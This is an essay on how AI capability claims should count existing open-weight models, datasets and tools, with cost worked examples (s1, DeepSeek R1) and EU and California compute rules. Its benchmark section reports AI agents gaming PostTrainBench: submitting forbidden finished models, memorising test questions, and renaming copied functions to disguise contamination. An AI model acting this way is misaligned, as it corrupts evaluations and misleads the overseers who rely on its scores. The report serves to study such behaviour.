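# Existing open-weight models, public datasets and tools as free resources in AI capability claims

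## What a capability claim says and where existing resources enter it

A capability claim is a statement about what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can or cannot do, such as proving a theorem, finding flaws in software or transcribing a language. Developers make such claims when they announce a model and when they argue that it is safe to release, and researchers and governments make them when they assess risk. The people making these claims nearly always assume that the model may use some things others have already made and published, such as the programming language it writes in. People agree much less about whether it may also download a finished model that already does the task, and allowing this can change the claim from "cannot" to "can".

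The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions include which resources already exist and who may use them for free.

### Open weights, fine-tuning, scaffolds and elicitation

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, so anyone can download, run and change the model, which is then called open-weight. (The label "open source" usually means that more is public, such as the code and the training data.) Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, stress that a developer can stop handing out new copies but cannot recall the old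 ones. An open-weight model is therefore a lasting public resource.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimate that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts, allowing it to do things a bare text model cannot, such as open a web page or run a program. The choice of scaffold sometimes has a large effect on scores. In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a test in which AI agents train small language models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own scaffold and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode as in Anthropic's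 own scaffold. The OpenCode figures come from single runs.

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance by any of these means, or by using better prompts or more computing power when the model runs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at the score a motivated bad actor could probably reach with comparable effort. It also acknowledges that there is no clear stopping point, because there will always be another way to improve the score.

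### The six items of a claim

A complete capability claim fixes six things:

- M, the model.
- T, the task, including the test that measures it.
- The success bar, the score that counts as doing the task.
- B, the budget: the money, computing power, time and labour that the claim allows. Even a careful budget has edges. Rank and colleagues cap the computing time for training and leave the agent's own running costs outside the cap.
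- F, the free resources: existing models, datasets, libraries and tools that anyone attempting the task may use without charging them to B.
- t, the date, which settles what F can contain and what everything else costs.

M can do T if some procedure p, using M and anything in F for free, costs at most B and produces a system that meets the bar s on T. In symbols, cost(p) ≤ B, not counting F, and score(p) ≥ s.

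Formal definitions in the research literature tend to cover part of this list. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as present when a model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays significantly above a threshold, even with small changes of wording. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) adds a computing budget and classifies a task as impossible if the model's probability of solving it is vanishingly small, and reliable if that probability is above a chosen floor. Neither definition has a term for F. Omitting it is reasonable when studying what training does to a model, but leaves a gap when a claim is about what people can do with the model.

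A harmless example shows the gap. Let M be a language model that reads and writes only text, together with a scaffold that lets it run code on a rented computer. Treating the scaffold as part of M is a choice. The task is to transcribe Welsh speech from the test recordings of Common Voice, a collection that Mozilla gathers from the public. M succeeds if its word error rate is 20% or less. This rate is the number of words it gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The budget is 100 dollars. If all of it is spent on computing, it buys 33 to 40 hours on an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI training, at the price Rank and colleagues assume.

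If F is empty, the attempt fails. The model cannot take in sound, so it has to build something that can, and the 100 dollars must pay for transcribed Welsh speech, software and computing time. Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) holds 158.55 hours of Welsh from 1,933 speakers, of which 124.11 hours are validated. To match the validated hours, the model could spend at most about 81 cents an hour, even if the whole budget went on speech. A smaller collection would not be enough either. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) recounts that researchers have had good results with less than ten hours of speech in a language, but they did so by adapting a large, already trained speech model, which is not available when F is empty.

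If F contains public recordings and code libraries but no trained models, the data is free and so is most of the software. Computing time still costs money, and running a training job still takes skill. People have run such jobs successfully. techiaith's *Kaldi / Vosk Welsh Speech Recognition*, from the language technology unit at Bangor University, describes a recogniser built with a free toolkit, and a pipeline that others can reproduce once they have downloaded the Common Voice recordings from Mozilla. *Development and Evaluation of Speech Recognition for the Welsh Language* (Jones, 2022) describes a voice assistant and an online transcription service built from Common Voice with two open development kits. (One of the kits, wav2vec2, normally starts from a model already trained on unlabelled audio, so that work only partly fits this case.) A text model might do the same unaided for 100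 dollars and get under 20%. These projects show that the materials are sufficient for experts, but they don't show that M would succeed.

Finally, let F include public speech models. Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech recogniser, does not meet the bar as released. *A Comparative Study of LLM-based ASR and Whisper in Low Resource* (2024) measured a word error rate of 31.86% on its Welsh test set, falling to 18.06% after a light form of fine-tuning. But the model using Whisper does not have to fine-tune it, because other people have published fine-tuned versions. techiaith's *whisper-large-v3-ft-cv-cy* is a Welsh version with a reported error rate of 18.50% on an earlier release of Common Voice. BuzzASR, a set of 102 single-language versions of Whisper released by Singh and colleagues, includes a Welsh one with a reported error rate of 5.98% on release 25. Its download page gives a complete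 program for using it in fewer than ten lines.

So M succeeds, and renting an H100 for several hours would still leave most of the money unspent. But the claim now gives almost no information about M, because a person could paste the same few lines into a computer and get the same transcripts without a language model.

The other items still matter in this easy version. The Welsh BuzzASR model has a reported error rate of 17.45% on FLEURS, another public set of recordings. If the maximum error rate were lowered to 10%, the same model would pass on Common Voice and fail on FLEURS. Both figures come from the model's makers, who trained it on other portions of the same two collections, so its error rate could well be higher on recordings from a Welsh kitchen or courtroom.

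### Can, cannot, and helps

People put F to work in three kinds of claim, and a choice that suits one of them can spoil another.

One working procedure is enough to establish that a model can do a task. Adding a resource to F can only add procedures, so if the model can do the task with few free resources, it can still do it when more are added. The claim is more impressive when F is short. We would learn something new about M if it trained a Welsh recogniser from raw recordings, but not if it fetched a finished one.

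An inability claim, that a model cannot do a task, concerns every procedure within the budget, including those nobody has tried. It is stronger when F includes more resources, the reverse of a capability claim. Suppose a company tests M on a machine with no internet connection and no speech models, and finds that it cannot transcribe Welsh. The result is accurate for that machine, but it is useless as a prediction about users, who can all download a speech model. If the task were dangerous, the result would give false comfort.

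*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) goes further and argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability, since later fine-tuning or scaffolding may succeed where the testers failed. In its main example, from cybersecurity, earlier tests had under-elicited a model. With a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, the model could exploit 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities at the first attempt, and all of them with several attempts. This is a good argument against an unqualified "cannot", but a weaker one against a claim that names its B, F and t, because testers can search the stated space hard, though never all of it.

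The third kind of claim is that a model gives people uplift, meaning a better chance of success or a faster route to it than they would have without the model (the baseline). Bengio and colleagues describe an uplift study as comparing people's performance on a task with the model and with a relevant baseline, such as internet access without AI. Free resources therefore belong on both sides of the comparison, and adding more of them can raise or lower the measured uplift. Once BuzzASR is public, M gives someone comfortable with code almost no uplift on the Welsh task. Someone who has never run a program might still gain a lot, because M can find the right download and run it.

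Marginal risk applies the same comparison to harm. It is the risk that a model adds to the baseline, as opposed to the total risk in the world with the model in it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the Bengio report, recorded a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness in this way. The consensus covers the concept much better than it covers the baseline:

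- Kapoor and colleagues compare open models with closed models or with older technology such as web search, and allow hypothetical baselines too, for instance a release of the same model through a company's servers only.
- *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from the risk with no use of large language models at all.
- *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other available models as useful, but warns against relying on it alone, because each release could then look like a small step while the total risk climbs.

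*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds the same variety among the leading developers. Two analysts who agree on every fact about a model can therefore report different marginal risks if only one includes last year's open-weight models in the baseline.

### Why neither extreme works

The two simplest rules for F are to exclude all public resources or to include them all, and both fail. Under the first, the claim describes a world without Welsh recordings, code libraries or Whisper, and no user or attacker lives in that world. The second gives M credit for the work of Mozilla's speakers, OpenAI's engineers and a university laboratory. It also implies that any model able to type a download command can do whatever any public model can do.

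Scaffolds and prompts raise a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model that can add, and that can multiply once a prompt explains and demonstrates the whole method of multiplying by repeated addition. According to the paper, there is no clear way to tell whether the prompt revealed an ability or supplied one. *The Master Key Hypothesis* offers a partial answer by separating latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. A downloaded speech recogniser fits neither description, because the ability exists, but in a different model.

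Rank and colleagues set explicit rules for which existing resources an agent may use in their test of post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent receives a small raw model, ten hours on one H100 GPU and access to the internet. It may use public datasets and libraries, but it may not train on the test questions or substitute another model for the one supplied. Without the ban on substitution, an agent could score well by submitting a finished assistant published by the raw model's developer. These assistants average 51.1% on the benchmark, against 23.2% for the best agent in March 2026. One agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted a ready-made assistant after its own training attempts had failed. An AI judge checks for such substitutions, and a run that it flags gets only the raw model's score.

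The gap has since narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.48% for GPT-5.6 Sol against 44.81% for the official assistant, on one raw model. The ban on substitutes is clearly right for measuring skill at post-training. But the score is misleading as a guide to whether a person with an agent and ten hours can end up with a good small assistant, since that person can download the official one.

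## What a starting point costs when it already exists

Downloading the official assistant costs a person almost nothing, but its developer paid for far more than ten hours on one chip. Anyone estimating the cost of that person's result has to decide how much of the developer's spending to include.

### Replacement cost, adaptation cost and zero

An analyst can count an existing model at its replacement cost, which is what it would take to make the model again from scratch, or at its adaptation cost, which is what a particular user spends to obtain the model, run it and fit it to the task. The analyst can also count the model as zero.

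The argument against charging replacement cost is that the money spent on the starting point is a sunk cost. Nobody can get it back, so people choosing what to do next should ignore it. A downloader has even less reason to count it, because somebody else spent it. The adaptation cost is the relevant number for judging whether a student, a small company or a criminal group could have some capability by the end of the week.

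People need the replacement cost for other questions, such as whether the same group could have succeeded if nobody had published the model. They also need it for forecasting, because a cheap result built on an expensive public model does not show that the next, better model will be cheap. At the time, Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* distinguished between copying a finished model from its outputs, which is cheap, and training one that goes beyond existing models, which probably stays expensive.

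Replacement cost is hard to estimate, though, because it falls as chips and methods improve and because it is unclear how much earlier work to count. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes using the previous generation of Qwen models to filter the new generation's training data and to write some of it. Someone rebuilding Qwen2.5 from scratch might therefore have to rebuild Qwen2 first.

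Pricing an existing resource at zero is reasonable when adapting it costs little relative to the budget, as with the ten-line Welsh transcriber. Applied in every case, a zero price hides where the capability came from and can also hide what the user still has to pay. F, the list of free resources, is best read as waiving only the replacement cost. Adaptation still comes out of the budget B, and a careful claim lists the replacement cost separately to show how much it relies on existing resources.

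### The s1 model in numbers

The difference between these prices can be very large. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to make a reasoning model, one that writes out long working before it answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters (weights), on 1,000 questions, mostly from mathematics and science. Each question had a worked solution, or reasoning trace, from a stronger closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 H100-hours.

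On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, s1 scored 56.7%, compared with 26.7% for the original Qwen model and 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The s1 score was 50.0% without a technique in which the software adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, s1 scored 59.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%. On MATH500, another mathematics test, s1 scored 93.0% and o1-preview 85.5%, but the original Qwen model already scored 84.0%.

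A standard approximation gives the computing that went into the Qwen model. Training takes about 6 × P × D arithmetic operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. The 6 is made up of roughly two operations per parameter to process a token and four more to work out the correction. The Qwen Team pre-trained on 18 trillion tokens, so:

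C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 operations.

This assumes that the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on the whole dataset once. It leaves out post-training, which included over a million examples and two stages of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The examples add little to the total, because the team went through them only twice and each had at most 32,768 tokens, which comes to at most about 0.4% of the pre-training tokens.

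There are two ways to estimate the computing used for fine-tuning. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens and the researchers trained on them five times, so the same formula gives about 4.5 × 10^18 operations. The base model took about 770,000 times as much. The other way is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed in use. A worked example in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second for an H100 and 50% of that speed in use. With those figures, the fine-tuning comes to 1.2 × 10^19 operations, and the base model took about 280,000 times as much. The two estimates would agree if the chips had run at about 18% of their peak speed. By either estimate, the base model took between 10^5 and 10^6 times as much computing as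 the fine-tuning.

At the same speed, the base model would need about 1.9 million H100-hours. At the 2.50 to 3 dollars an hour that Rank and colleagues assume for their post-training test, this would cost about 4.8 to 5.7 million dollars.

| Item | H100-hours | Rental cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning s1 on 1,000 examples | 7 | about 18 to 21 |
| Comparison run on all 59,029 examples collected | 394 | about 1,000 to 1,200 |
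| Pre-training the Qwen model (estimate) | about 1.9 million | about 4.9 to 5.8 million |

The last figure is a minimum. It covers one successful run, with no failed attempts, data preparation or salaries.

### What the 50 dollars did not cover

The press reported that s1 cost less than 50 dollars. SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025) is typical. Niklas Muennighoff had told TechCrunch that he could rent the necessary computing for about 20 dollars. *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model* (Bailey, 2025) repeats his remark and notes that the Qwen model was a free download. Seven hours at 2.50 to 3 dollars an hour comes to about 20 dollars, so the figure was accurate for renting chips for the final run, but it was wrong to treat it as the price of the capability.

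The Qwen model is the largest omission, and the worked solutions are another. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer every one. The reasoning traces averaged 3,600 tokens, or about 212 million in total, and they kept 1,000 of the traces. Google does not publish Gemini's size, but if Gemini used 32 billion parameters for each token, like the Qwen model, writing all 59,029 traces would have taken about 1.4 × 10^19 operations, three times the formula's estimate for the fine-tuning.

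Choosing the 1,000 examples also took work. The team ran two Qwen models on the questions to find the hard ones, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the grader, and then had Claude sort the questions by subject. The selection seems to have helped: a model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7% on AIME 2024, against 50.0% for the chosen ones. The difference is only four questions, so I would not rely on its exact size. Training on all 59,029 examples gave 53.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50.0%, but took 56 times as much computing. Reaching this level therefore took either the selection work or the much longer training run, and the headline figure included neither of these, nor the time of the ten authors.

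It is less clear how much of the new ability came from the base model. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesise that Qwen had already learned to reason in pre-training and that their examples merely activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same model, says more confidently that the result reveals a latent capability. In a later experiment, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the base model and the questions but replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. The score on AIME 2025, without the "Wait" trick, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. If the examples only activated an existing ability, it is odd that the choice of teacher mattered so much. A full replacement cost would probably have to include part of the cost of the teacher, which nobody outside Google can work out for Gemini.

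### Similar headlines before and after s1

Researchers at Stanford set the pattern in March 2023 with Alpaca, a model that followed instructions roughly as OpenAI's systems did and cost them less than 600 dollars. They spent under 500 dollars on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and under 100 dollars on renting chips. The total excluded the cost of making LLaMA, the Meta model they started from. In January 2025, the title of the Sky-T1 announcement gave a budget of 450 dollars for a reasoning model trained on 17,000 examples from another open-weight model.

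A larger case followed in September 2025, when DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed account of R1 in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the company had made the model for $300,000. That sum paid for turning an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, into a reasoning model. DeepSeek had earlier put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, nearly 19 times as much.

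This is a much smaller omission than s1's, but in one way it is harder to excuse, because the s1 team got Qwen for free, whereas DeepSeek paid for V3 itself. The $300,000 is a fair estimate of the cost of downloading V3 and repeating the later stage, but a poor estimate of what a company would need to spend to become another DeepSeek.

### Cost as a share of the original training

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues used a tidier way to report such results. They express the one-time computing an improvement requires as a percentage of the computing that trained the original model, so readers can still see how much was inherited. They also measure the benefit in computing. If a model trained with computing C performs as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. For example, they estimate that fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's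 explanations took about 2.5% of the computing used in the original training and gave a gain of about 10. They took these figures from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single one.

On this scale s1 cost between 0.0001% and 0.0004% of its base model's training. The smallest non-zero figure in their survey is about 0.001%.

Fine-tuning takes 6 × P × D_new operations and pre-training took 6 × P × D_old, so P cancels and the ratio is D_new/D_old, the new tokens as a share of the old ones. This percentage shows how much training someone added, but not who could afford to add it. One percent of the Qwen model's pre-training costs about $50,000, while one percent of the $50 million that Davidson and colleagues cite for GPT-4 is $500,000. These dollar figures also leave out labour, which in a project like s1 probably costs more than the chips.

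Later work still separates inherited computing from added computing, but does not always express one as a percentage of the other. The test by Rank and colleagues uses an absolute limit, a ten-hour cap, which is easier to convert into a price. The European Commission has kept the ratio and uses it to set a legal threshold.

### What stays costly after a free download

The first cost of using a free model is hardware. The Qwen model's 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes in the usual format, at two bytes each. This fits on one 80-gigabyte H100 but not on an ordinary laptop, although Alibaba also publishes compressed versions. Fine-tuning needs at least four times as much memory, because the training software also stores a correction and two running averages for each parameter. At two bytes per value, this comes to 256 gigabytes before counting the memory needed to process text, so a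 person who can run the model may be unable to train it.

Running the model costs money every time. s1 reached its best AIME 2024 score with an average of about 7,300 tokens of thinking per question. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so each question takes about 4.7 × 10^14 operations. After about 9,600 questions, answering has used as much computing as fine-tuning did. The cost of answering hardly matters for a single demonstration, but it soon becomes the main expense for a service with many users. With other improvements, nearly all the cost comes from running the model. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, having a second model choose among 100 attempted answers added about 0.05% to the training cost and made each use about 200 times as expensive.

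Skill is harder to price, but one s1 experiment gives an idea of its value. In one version, the training software cut examples off at 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of them. The resulting model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024 and used about 20,700 thinking tokens per question. A model trained with a limit of 32,768 tokens scored 50.0% and used about 7,000. Someone who got that setting wrong would have spent a similar amount on training a worse model that cost about three times as much to run.

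Somebody then has to fit the model into a working system, and even measuring its performance reliably is awkward. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly with the number of questions processed at once, or with how the software divided the model among chips, even with a fixed random seed. A small numerical difference can change one token far into a long chain of reasoning and lead to a different answer.

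Finally, a free download comes with a licence. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but the 3-billion one has a research licence and the 72-billion one a licence of Alibaba's own. A team that picks a different size may therefore have to pay, or ask permission. Terms can apply to a model's outputs too. The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* pointed out that Google forbids customers to use Gemini's programming interface to develop competing models. DeepSeek allows people to train new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. An academic group may treat such terms lightly, a company with lawyers usually can't, and a criminal will ignore them, so the same download can have different prices for different actors. (Whether a restricted model should count as available in the first place is a separate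 question.)

The European Commission has a strict legal test for whether a model is free and open-source. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. The Commission also counts a model as paid if its developer charges businesses for it, even if academics can use it for free.

### How the law counts inherited computing

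Several laws set duties by the amount of computing used to train a model, so their drafters had to decide what carries over to someone who downloads one. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider takes on extra obligations. In its guidelines, the European Commission uses 10^23 operations as a rough threshold above which it treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

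To decide whether a model poses systemic risk, the European Commission counts all the operations used to train it, including those that trained any existing weights the developer started from. By this count, s1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, almost all of them from training the model it was built on, which puts it below the threshold for systemic risk.

The Commission normally treats someone who modifies another developer's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the Qwen model, a third is about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, some 90,000 times the higher estimate for s1's fine-tuning. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties that apply to such models.

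The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach a third, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It chose a relative threshold because a given amount of new data takes more computing on a larger model, and a fixed number would have treated small and large models unequally. The rule has some odd effects:

- A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original figure has to use a third of 10^23 instead, if the original model does not pose systemic risk. For a model like Qwen's, that is about 35 times stricter than the true third.
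- If four groups in turn each add 30%, they more than double the computing behind the model and none of them crosses the line. The Commission does reserve the right to judge individual cases.

For synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model, the count depends on whether the data is public. A developer that keeps the data private counts the computing used to generate it, including the computing used for discarded samples. It counts none of this if the data is public, because synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. In either case, the computing used to train the model that wrote the data is excluded. If the s1 team had kept its data private, a full count would have included the computing Gemini used on all 59,029 questions. Because the team published the data, that computing is left out, although the resulting model is the same.

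I can see why the Commission did this, since a developer usually cannot find out how much computing went into someone else's closed model. But a company that copies much of a very large model's ability through its outputs can report a small number, and readers can then learn little from the official count about where the capability came from.

California also counts inherited computing. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model above the threshold therefore stays above it however little work a later developer adds. That developer doesn't automatically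 take on the Act's duties for frontier developers, because the Act defines a frontier developer by the computing that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Seven hours of fine-tuning on a downloaded frontier model should not be enough to meet that definition.

An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a fixed threshold for fine-tuning. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, it would have covered anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model. That is 30% of the training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's threshold of one third, but 3% for a model trained with 10^27. For the original model to be covered, its training also had to have cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing when training began. Using the price at that date avoids relying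 on a replacement cost that falls every year.

In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature accepts that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that it may then need to pass further laws. The s1 case gives some support to this, since fine-tuning doubled the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 while adding less than a thousandth of one percent to its total compute.

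## Which models, datasets and tools a claim should treat as available

The price of a public resource matters only if the claim lets the model under test use it. Somebody has to decide this for every item on F, the list of free resources, and in practice people apply a general rule.

### Four rules of admission

The table applies four rules, from the narrowest to the widest, to the task of transcribing Welsh with an error rate of at most 20% for 100 dollars.

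| Rule | What the model may use for free | Result on the Welsh task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Its own weights and a bare computer | Fails |
| No AI | Recordings, code libraries and ordinary software | Unknown: experts have built recognisers this way, but nobody has shown that the model can |
| No ready-made solution | All of that, plus public AI that does not already do the task | Plausible: light fine-tuning brings Whisper to 18.06% |
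| Everything public | Anything that anyone can download | Succeeds by fetching a Welsh transcriber |

Nobody can strictly apply *Nothing*, the standard under which no existing models, datasets or tools count as available. A text model has been trained on manuals and source code for speech software, and deleting the software from the test computer doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

The *No AI* rule has an unclear boundary, because so much public data now comes from AI models or has passed through them. A tester would have no more success than the European Commission in separating this data from the rest. The rule is also out of date, because a person with 100 dollars and some Welsh recordings can now download Whisper.

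*No ready-made solution* is a compromise whose effect depends on what "already does the task" means. A program that transcribes nothing has an error rate of 100%, so reaching 20% means closing a gap of 80 points. Whisper as released, at 31.86%, closes 85% of that gap, and a public model at 24% would close 95% of it. If M may use the 24% model, the claim is only about the last four points. These may be the hardest points to gain, but a reader who sees only "M can transcribe Welsh" will imagine a much larger achievement. If M may not use it, the tester needs a cut-off for models that fall short of the 20% bar, and the same problem arises with a model that falls just short of the cut-off.

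A rule based on scores can also have the absurd effect of making a task harder when its target is relaxed. Suppose someone raises the permitted error rate from 20% to 35%. Whisper as released now meets the target, so the rule excludes it, and M has to start from raw recordings. M might be able to reach 20% with Whisper but unable to reach 35% without it.

The tester can avoid this problem by naming the excluded resources and choosing them by what they were built for. For the Welsh task, the tester could exclude every model fine-tuned for Welsh and allow Whisper, which is a general multilingual model. The list then stays the same when the bar changes. Choosing what to exclude still takes judgement, since Whisper was also trained on some Welsh. The tester should therefore publish the score that the best permitted model gets on its own. Readers who know that M started at 31.86% can see how much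 further it had to go to reach the bar.

*Everything public* gives M credit for other people's work and also lets it look up the test answers. Mozilla publishes the sentences that Common Voice speakers read aloud, including those in the test recordings, so M could get a 0% error rate by copying them. It couldn't do this with a recording from a real kitchen, which has no published transcript. Anyone using this rule therefore has to exclude the test answers, even though they are public.

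With that exception, *Everything public* is the right rule for an inability claim, because people who want to misuse a model will not follow a narrower one. *No ready-made solution* suits a claim about M's own skill. *No AI* is mostly useful for describing a baseline in which nobody has AI.

### Models: a ban on the finished assistant

PostTrainBench is the most carefully worked example of *No ready-made solution*. Rank and colleagues give the agents four raw models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correct instructions for other software). For each of the 28 pairings of model and test, the agent has ten hours to train the model and receives no starter code or training data. The overall score gives more weight to tests on which the official assistants improve least on the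 raw models.

The most useful part of the design is that the AI judge's instructions regulate how an agent uses a model as well as which models it uses. An agent may download another model to look at it or run it, but may not fine-tune it, submit it or study its internals. The official assistant therefore counts as a free resource only for some purposes.

This leaves a gap, because an agent that may run the official assistant could apparently have it write training examples, and so copy some of its ability without submitting it. Rank and colleagues expect that matching the official assistants will probably require methods such as learning from a stronger model's outputs. The s1 results suggest that the choice of teacher can matter a great deal, so a ban on ready-made solutions should specify whether agents may use a finished model as a teacher.

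The rules clearly ban submitting a finished model, but agents have still done it. In an early version of the test, Claude downloaded a finished model instead of training the raw one. The designers then tightened the instructions and added the judge. In a later run, Claude noticed that the finished model was good at function calling, reread its instructions and went back to the raw model. Kimi K2.5 did submit a finished model, and explained why in a comment in its script. A flagged run receives the raw model's score, which is what the agent would have got by doing nothing. That is a fair penalty in a test of training skill, since the agent had trained nothing that worked.

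It is harder to establish how much of the task the permitted raw models can already do, because their scores depend on the prompt. They average 7.5% when the prompt contains only the question and 18.1% when it also contains a few worked examples. The examples help because, without them, the models often give a correct answer in the wrong format. The best agent scored 23.2% in March 2026, which is about three times the lower figure but only about five points above the higher one.

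The same caution applies to newer results. *TrainExplorer* reports that Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the raw models, scored 4.52% before training, 27.48% after training by GPT-5.5 and 30.77% after training by Claude Opus 4.8, alongside the 36.48% already mentioned for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the same weighting, the scores that Rank and colleagues report for this model with worked examples in the prompt come to about 28.7%. Adding those examples would therefore have beaten GPT-5.5's ten hours of work and come within about two points of Opus 4.8's result. A tester who wants to know how close a public model already is to the threshold first has to try to get the highest score they can from it.

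A finished model is not always the best available solution. On function calling, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's raw Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own assistant scored 67%. This comparison calls for caution because the agent was aiming at a single test, while Google's assistant has to be good at many other things. In the ten-hour runs, the same agent also trained three of the four raw models on the function-calling test's own answers, although the 89% presumably comes from a run that the judge did not flag.

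### Datasets: contest rules and answer keys

That agent may have made an honest mistake, because the function-calling test's questions and answers are in a section labelled "train" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Other cases were less innocent. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test and repeated them ten times so that its model would memorise them. Claude Opus 4.6 trained on problems copied from a coding test and in one case changed the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. In all, the judge raised 23 flags over test data against five agents.

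The hardest case was a public collection of coding exercises that includes problems derived from the coding test. It is the dataset equivalent of the 95% model. Programmers would ordinarily use a collection like this, but some unknown part of it gives away the test's answers. The judge's instructions treat unclear overlaps as forbidden, which is strict but gives every agent the same rule.

Organizers of machine learning contests have dealt with such questions for years. On Kaggle, a platform where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model, some contests allow external data and others don't, so a guide to the platform published by Packt advises entrants to read each competition's rules. The rules of one Kaggle trading contest, reposted by HeroX, let contestants share code or data with everybody on the forums but not privately outside their team. The concern is fairness, meaning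 that no contestant should have something the others cannot get.

DrivenData, which runs similar contests, states its conditions in more detail. For a contest on recordings of schoolchildren's reading exercises, its *Problem description* allows outside data and models if they are freely and publicly available to all participants under a permissive licence. DrivenData's formal rules explicitly mention pre-trained models and require a licence that permits commercial use. A Welsh contest with these rules would be close to *Everything public*, since a team could start from a finished Welsh transcriber if its licence were permissive enough. In another contest, DrivenData also lets entrants use private data, as long as they can share it with the organisers for checking.

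Some contests also require datasets to have been public by a certain date. A 2020 contest on predicting retweets allowed any dataset that was public before the competition began. Two contestants, myaunraitau and vinayaka (2020), questioned this rule in *COVID-19 Retweet Prediction Challenge Forum*. One asked which day counted as the beginning, and the other pointed out that a recent dataset might contain the tweets in the test set.

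Contest rules about which resources entrants may use can mislead when copied into a risk assessment. A contest may exclude a model whose licence forbids commercial use, both to keep the contest fair and to let the sponsor use the winning entry. But a criminal would use the model anyway, so a risk assessment that excludes it could underestimate what criminals can do.

*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) adapts 75 Kaggle competitions into a test for AI agents, leaving out competitions that need data from other websites. An agent gets the competition's data, 24 hours and a machine with one mid-range chip. It wins a medal if its result would have earned one against the human entrants. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the competitions.

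The rules are stricter than Kaggle's own in several respects:

- The agent may not look at other people's solutions, although many are public on Kaggle and GitHub.
- It may not call another company's language model for help.
- It has to train or run a separate model to make its predictions, and may not simply write them down from its own knowledge.
- A program compares its code with the 50 leading public solutions and disqualifies anything more than 60% similar to one of them, pending review.

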